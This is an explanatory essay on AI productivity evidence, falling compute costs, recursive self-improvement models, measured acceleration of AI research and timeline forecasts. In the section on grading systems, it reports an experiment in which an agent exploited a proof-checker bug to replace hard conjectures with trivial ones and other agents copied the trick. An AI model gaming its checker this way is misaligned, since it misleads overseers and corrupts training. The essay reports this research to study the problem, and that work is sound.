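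One study looked at three generations of coding tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The number of commits, or saved sets of changes, rose further with each generation, by 40%, then 140%, then 180%. The later stages of production gained much less.

| What developers produced | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (1 = before) |
|---|---|
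| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a version of the task model in which people still have to review the code and prepare it for release. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which implies stronger bottlenecks than the 0.5 used above. If that value applied to the whole economy, making half of all tasks free would raise output only 1.26-fold if workers stayed put and 2.5-fold if they moved.

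Part of the decline between stages may occur simply because agents can write long code for small features, so 17 times as many lines need not mean 17 times as much useful work. The difference between commits and releases is harder to explain this way, though the study covers public code and misses most software that companies build for their own use.

For productivity to rise, people also have to use what developers release. In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four marketplaces. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find the good ones, and the data don't show which explanation is right.

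He et al. followed 802 developers at one software company for 28 months. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached it in the tenth month, when active developers were writing 2.09 times as many pull requests as before the announcement. The researchers attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI use and the rest to changes that affected everyone at the company. More cautious statistical methods give a smaller effect, so its size is uncertain.

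The timing supports the claim that firms have to adapt. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and most of the later gain went to heavy users. Adoption raised output by 44% in newer parts of the codebase, but in parts from before 2022 the effect was 12% and could have been due to chance. Review became the bottleneck as the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the company passed much of the checking to AI. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, but the share that developers later had to undo did not rise.

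This reorganisation took ten months, compared with decades for electricity. However, the company was unusually well placed, because its staff were keen on AI tools and had unlimited access to them. He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound for the industry, and they couldn't measure what the extra code was worth.

### Evidence from the wider economy

Most American firms do not yet use AI. Korinek and colleagues cite Census Bureau figures showing that 18% of firms used it in late 2025. Those firms employed 32% of workers, so larger companies were adopting it faster. The share of firms had reached a quarter by December 2026, according to Census figures reported by Fortune.

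Much of this use is light. Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. Profit is a poor measure of productivity, because competition can force companies to pass their savings on to customers. But if AI were already transforming typical firms, more of them would probably have reported an effect.

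Korinek and colleagues point out that muted effects like these are consistent both with AI's impact staying modest and with the start of their extreme scenario, since the scenarios hardly diverge before 2027.

### Whether falling prices are enough

The rapidly falling price of what AI can already do may be enough to raise productivity. Genewein and colleagues call the result "Cognitive Industrialization". They assume that hardware improves 1.5-fold a year and that the efficiency of running models improves threefold, which together cut the cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. A workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten. Their forecast does not depend on better models or continued growth in spending on chips.

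On this view, anyone could eventually pay a few dollars for a run like those that produced the mathematical proofs of 2026. Many suppliers would offer the same standard service, as happened with factory goods in the Industrial Revolution, and companies would make it part of their ordinary work.

Prices have recently fallen even faster. In *The plunging price of thought*, an Epoch AI report, Roodman (2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate that the cost of AI is falling four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing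 did and 18 times as fast as the cost of lithium batteries.

The price falls at very different rates on different tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. Roodman's benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, where answers are easy to mark. The price of work that is harder to mark, such as a competent legal negotiation, may be falling more slowly.

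Falling prices are a strong reason to think that higher productivity doesn't require a new technology. If today's models can do a task well but cost too much, a few years of price cuts will make them affordable. Falling prices are a weaker reason to think that firms won't need to reorganise, because cheaper AI doesn't change a company's approval process. At the company that He and colleagues studied, price was no obstacle for any developer, but the gains still took months and differed greatly between heavy and light users.

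Cheaper AI also can't raise the growth rate for long by itself. Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it and $10 when AI does, so switching to AI saves $90. A 13-fold price cut then lowers the AI's cost to 77 cents, saving another $9.23, and a second 13-fold cut saves about 71 cents more. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the switch, and later price cuts matter mostly if they make AI affordable for new tasks. Genewein and colleagues accept that tasks which still need people could become economic bottlenecks, and that much useful work may require newer models that cost more to run. Demand can also grow faster than prices fall. At He and colleagues' company, the monthly bill for one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

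Cheaper AI would bring some new tasks within reach even without better models, because it could make many more attempts wherever a program can check the result. If prices fell 13-fold a year, 300 attempts would cost as much in a little over two years as one does now. But if a person has to spend ten minutes checking each attempt, checking all 300 would take 50 hours, however cheap the AI became.

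## From human level to superintelligence, and whether AI can find the missing methods

An AI system as capable as a typical person would still fall far short of ASI, which has to outdo tens of thousands of coordinated experts. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to ASI: further scaling, a new paradigm, large numbers of human-level systems working together, and AI doing the research that improves AI. Several of these could happen at once, and progress on one would help the others. The last route matters most to the dispute over whether breakthroughs are needed, because scaled-up models might discover the methods that scaling lacks.

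### Scaling a single system past human level

Human ability does not appear to limit what AI can achieve. In mathematics, where a program can check the answer, AI systems have already solved problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because today's models already are.

Their theoretical argument that progress need not stop at human level uses AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives simpler ones a higher starting probability. It updates those probabilities with each observation and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but programs can approximate it, and more compute makes the approximations better. Pretraining resembles part of what AIXI does, since a network that predicts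 many kinds of data well has to find the patterns behind them.

The theory does not make that progress practical. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so an exhaustive search needs 35 times as much compute to look one move further. A thousand times the compute lets the search look about two moves further, one for each player. Strong chess programs instead learn which moves to ignore. They need far less compute as a result, but they can miss good moves that break the usual pattern. Genewein and colleagues conclude that more compute helps a model only up to a point, after which somebody has to find a better method. They add that the performance of today's models levels off fairly quickly as they get more thinking time.

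A paradigm shift could remove such limits, but Genewein and colleagues expect shifts to come mainly after the present methods stall.

### Millions of copies

If individual models stopped improving at human level, developers could still run more copies of them. Copying a program also copies everything it has learned, and copies can exchange experience much faster than people can talk. This is why Genewein and colleagues think millions of fast human-level copies would already amount to a superintelligence.

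There is probably enough hardware for this. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, estimates that the world's compute could do the work of about 100 million people with GPT-5's abilities, and that one H100 chip could run about ten of them. Genewein and colleagues' standard for ASI is roughly 30,000 experts working for ten years, or 300,000 person-years. Finishing that work in one year would take 300,000 copies running at human speed on 30,000 H100s. Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, could run 50 such teams, or five if an AGI needed ten times as much compute as GPT-5.

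This calculation assumes that the work divides perfectly. Let s be the share of a task that has to happen in sequence, N the number of workers and v their speed compared with a person. The time they need, as a fraction of the time one person would take, is:

time = (s + (1 − s)/N) / v

If 1% of the work is sequential, 30,000 people finish almost 100 times faster than one person. A million workers at the same speed finish about 100 times faster, so the extra 970,000 add almost nothing. A million AI copies would finish ten times faster than the human team only if each copy worked about ten times faster than a person. Genewein and colleagues' argument therefore depends more on the copies' speed than on their number.

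Thinking faster doesn't help when the delay is physical. A trial that measures five-year survival has to follow patients for five years. AI could choose better drugs to test, but even a superintelligent AI could not finish such a trial ten times sooner.

Some problems also seem to need one exceptional mind. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves. More average players probably wouldn't have changed the result, because choosing a good plan in chess doesn't split into small jobs. Identical copies of a model could have a further weakness, since they tend to make the same mistakes. Genewein and colleagues point out that human organisations benefit from specialists with different skills, whereas today's AI "specialists" are often the same model with different instructions. Nobody knows how much such a group can gain beyond doing more work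 in parallel.

History gives the argument better support. Human-level minds made every scientific discovery before AI, and most of those discoveries built on other people's work. A large population of copies running ten times faster than people could do a century of thinking in a decade, though not a century of experiments. But scientists also get better at their work over the years, so the comparison holds only if the copies can gain lasting skill too, through continual learning or frequent retraining on what they had all done. If they can, they would probably reach ASI in engineering, mathematics and other fields where the work can be divided and people can check the results. The case is weaker for fields that depend on slow experiments or on ideas that no copy can have.

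### Grading a system that exceeds its graders

Training needs a score, and people can't reliably score work they don't understand. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement.

Small errors in grading matter more as tasks get harder. Suppose a grader accepts 99% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones. If 1% of a model's answers are correct, half of the answers the grader accepts are wrong. If only one in 10,000 is correct, about 99% of the accepted answers are wrong, so training reinforces mostly mistakes. This example is optimistic because it assumes the model doesn't learn which wrong answers the grader tends to accept.

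AI agents already exploit such errors. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they could not stop the others.

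Several kinds of score don't depend on a human judge. In a game such as Go, two programs can play each other, and the rules decide who wins. A proof checker can check any proof a system writes, as long as the checker has no bugs. A forecast of a telescope's next measurement can be checked against that measurement, even if no person could have made the forecast. Genewein and colleagues suggest using open-ended goals such as scientific progress, but feedback from those is rare and slow.

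Another approach is to divide a judgement into parts small enough for people or weaker models to check. This should help with a long computer program. It may fail for a business strategy, because each part can look sensible even when the whole strategy is a mistake.

Paul Christiano invented the method of training language models on human ratings. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he says that better graders and fixes for such exploits will help for the next few model generations. He thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control, and he hopes AI will help find a solution. The evaluation problem seems unlikely to stop progress in mathematics and programming, but it could leave a system much less capable, or less trustworthy, in everything else.

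### AI that improves AI

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three forms. In the first, AI writes better code and designs for the next system. In the second, it produces better training data. In the third, groups of agents divide their work more efficiently and use the savings to grow.

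If present methods can produce a good enough AI researcher, that researcher may find a way to add continual learning or replace the transformer. This possibility weakens the argument that AGI is far away because LLMs lack some essential ability. The result would not come from scaling alone, because the methods would change, but people would not have to make the breakthrough.

A simple model shows when such a loop would speed up. Let A be the efficiency of AI methods, so that doubling A has the same effect as doubling compute. L is the amount of research labour and E is the compute available for experiments. Then:

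growth rate of A = k × L^a × E^(1−a) / A^β

The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, measures how much labour matters compared with experiments. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, maintaining the same rate of progress takes 2^β times as much research.

When people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. When AI does it, methods that are twice as efficient let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. With a fixed number of chips, the growth rate is then proportional to A^(a−β). Progress accelerates by itself if a is greater than β. If β is greater, each improvement makes the next one come more slowly, and growth depends on adding more chips.

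Two predictions give rough estimates of a. In a July 2026 note published by METR (2026), a researcher guesses that making AI researchers 3.5 times as productive would double the overall pace of progress, which implies a = ln 2/ln 3.5, or about 0.55. Todd expects a 1.6-fold gain in productivity to raise the pace 1.2-fold, which implies a is about 0.39.

The best-known evidence for β comes from computer chips. Genewein and colleagues cite a finding by Bloom and colleagues (2020) that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Over roughly 21 doublings, that gives β = (log₂ 18)/21, or about 0.2. With a at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency would then make progress 23% faster. If efficiency were already growing threefold a year, the formula would give infinite efficiency after about three years, though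 real systems would reach some other limit long before that.

AI research may get harder much faster than chip research did. If laboratories had to double their research effort every year to keep efficiency tripling annually, β would be ln 2/ln 3, or 0.63, and each doubling would make progress 9% slower. The number of AI researchers has grown very fast, which favours a high value, but outsiders can't measure the laboratories' total effort well enough to choose between 0.2 and 0.63. The threshold for an explosion lies between those two values, so the model alone can't show whether one would happen.

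### How much AI speeds up AI research

Salvaggio notes that by May 2026, Claude was writing 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. That share is a poor measure of research speed. Anthropic distinguishes engineering from research, which includes choosing experiments and interpreting results. A researcher who spends 40% of the week coding and becomes eight times faster at it gets only 1.54 times as much done.

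Anthropic's staff reported larger gains. According to Todd, their median estimate in February was that Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive, and their average estimate for Mythos Preview was fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the fourfold figure means the company would be just as happy without any AI assistance if its technical staff worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt considers that very unlikely and estimates a gain of about 1.6-fold.

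We have good reason to distrust such surveys. METR (2026) criticised an earlier one for its small sample and the framing of its questions. In METR's experiment of early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced programmers by about 20%, although the programmers thought the tools had helped. That result is out of date, and METR has struggled to replace it. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers no longer want to take part because they would have to do some tasks without AI. Those who still take part are probably the ones who benefit least from AI.

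METR has since compared two models instead. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is a large gain for models released four months apart. But it comes from a pilot of one task with a clear numerical goal, and it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with using no AI.

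The most direct evidence is a company-wide report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), mentioned earlier in connection with pretraining. A METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for the report, from August to October 2026, with access to internal benchmark scores, compute figures and staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the report's main estimate is that scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

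The result depends on how METR analyses the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The scores also come from well-defined tasks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that the data from released models alone could reflect a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in pace. The acceleration is much clearer when unreleased models are included.

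METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. With the values of a above, AI would have to make researchers 2.6 to 3.9 times as productive to produce that speedup, which is much closer to the staff survey than to Greenblatt's earlier estimate. Either the researchers were less mistaken than critics thought, later models helped a lot more, or METR's 80% is too high. Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

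Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with automated research as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A one-time doubling of speed is weaker evidence for compounding than for acceleration, because a useful tool whose benefits soon level off could also cause it.

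### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

In the model above, more labour can always make up, at least partly, for a shortage of experiments. If researchers need both in fairly fixed proportions, extra AI labour soon stops helping. The next table compares the two cases when experimental compute stays fixed. The first column of results uses the model above with a = 0.5. The second uses the bottleneck formula from the task model, 1/(0.5/L + 0.5/E), with E = 1.

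| Increase in research labour | Research output, flexible mix | Research output, strong bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 1.87 | 1.56 |
| 10-fold | 3.16 | 1.82 |
| 100-fold | 10 | 1.98 |

At a 3.5-fold increase, the two results are too close to tell apart with METR's measurements. At a 100-fold increase, one assumption gives a tenfold speed-up and the other barely a doubling. The acceleration at Anthropic so far is therefore compatible with either an explosion or an early plateau.

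There is evidence both that a shortage of compute for experiments would slow AI researchers and that they could partly work around it. Laboratories already use more compute on experiments than on final training runs, and the rising price of chip rental suggests that they would use more if they could get it. Genewein and colleagues point out that even very fast digital researchers would have to run ever larger experiments and wait for the results. But more efficient methods reduce the compute each experiment needs, careful tests on small networks can reveal some methods that work at scale, and a better researcher wastes fewer runs. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

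In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that AI makes AI research much easier. He expected at least a year of rapid progress but not a fast takeoff. His view fits the model if β is greater than a, or if experiments are a strong bottleneck. In both cases, AI speeds up research without setting off an explosion.

### Scott Alexander on waiting for a new paradigm

Even if people have to find the missing method themselves, it may not take long. Scott Alexander argues this in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He starts from Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so by this rule the median wait for an equally important advance is nine more years.

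One common formula for the rule gives the chance of a new paradigm within w years as w/(e + w), where e is the age of the current one. If the current paradigm is nine years old, the chance is 25% (3/12) within three years and 53% within ten. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. Many people who think LLMs are enough expect AGI in about the same time. Alexander concludes that needing a new paradigm is no reason to treat AGI as a problem for the distant future.

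The rule is crude, and the history of neural networks shows that it can be far off. On Alexander's list of landmarks, the multi-layer network of 1967 is followed by the deep learning of 2010. In 1976, the rule would have given even odds of another landmark by 1985. The wait lasted another 34 years, and under the rule, the probability of waiting at least that long was about 21%. The result also depends on which advances are counted. If AGI needs two new ideas, or one particular idea, the chance of having what it needs within three years is lower than 25%.

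To the objection that easy discoveries come first, Alexander replies that fields usually attract more researchers as they grow, which has kept the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI research is growing unusually fast. He also expects a new paradigm to spread quickly. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but most of that time went into scaling up, and the data centres now exist. This second argument works best for a new architecture that trains on existing data. A system that has to learn from physical experience, as LeCun and Sutton want, would also need robots, sensors and time, which a data centre can't replace.

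He also argues that laboratories have little reason to pursue new paradigms while LLMs keep improving. If progress stopped, they would try the proposals they already had, and growth would resume from where it left off. Something like this happened recently, when reinforcement learning and longer thinking kept OpenAI's models improving while its pretraining loss stayed nearly flat. But these methods extended the same paradigm, and OpenAI could build them on existing models, so their success doesn't show that a replacement for the transformer would be ready when needed.

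Alexander's argument therefore counters the claim that AGI must be many decades away because LLMs can't reach it. It gives no reason to expect a new paradigm by 2030, since under his own rule the chance of a transformer-sized advance within four years is 31%.

### Who expects what

Dwarkesh Patel was for a long time one of the best-known sceptics of short timelines. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he wrote that the laboratories' heavy investment in training models on specific office skills made little sense if a system that learned like a person was near. In November 2026, he announced that he expects superintelligence by 2030, largely because of how fast AI advanced in mathematics. He still says, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), that weak learning limits how useful models are at work, and that people are wrong to think GPT-6 could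 automate all office jobs. But he now expects AI research itself to accelerate.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed with this in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil mainly doubts that there will be a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself through many orders of magnitude with a fixed stock of chips and little new data. He gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years because he thinks there is too little evidence for it. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. He expects companies to fully automate AI research sometime between 2027 and 2029, and thinks that problems such as poor sample efficiency will then disappear fairly quickly.

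The forecasts below also include Christiano's from his interview with Patel, Legg's and Hassabis's from public statements in autumn 2026, and those of a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polled in April and May and reported on in June.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | One in three within a year, if nobody slows down |
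| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human team working without AI | 2027, if nobody slows down |
| Legg | Minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that makes AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
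| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Superforecasters on the panel | AI that beats top-tenth professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 |
| Experts on the panel | The same | Median 2050 |

Much of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from differences between the milestones. Legg's minimal AGI requires only typical human ability, while the panel's milestone requires AI to beat nine out of ten professionals in every such occupation, so a single difficult profession could delay it by years. The panel's medians are also conditional on the milestone arriving this century. The panelists answered before GPT-6 Astra and the mathematical results of November, and might give earlier dates now.

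Kokotajlo and Erdil gave different odds on the same event because they disagree about whether advances in AI research will speed up further advances, the part of the argument with the least data. Patel notes that both consider the gap between their odds fairly small. Erdil's timelines have also shortened a lot since an earlier interview with Patel, when he expected the automation of all remote work to take about 30 years. He now expects full automation around 2040, and he predicts that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
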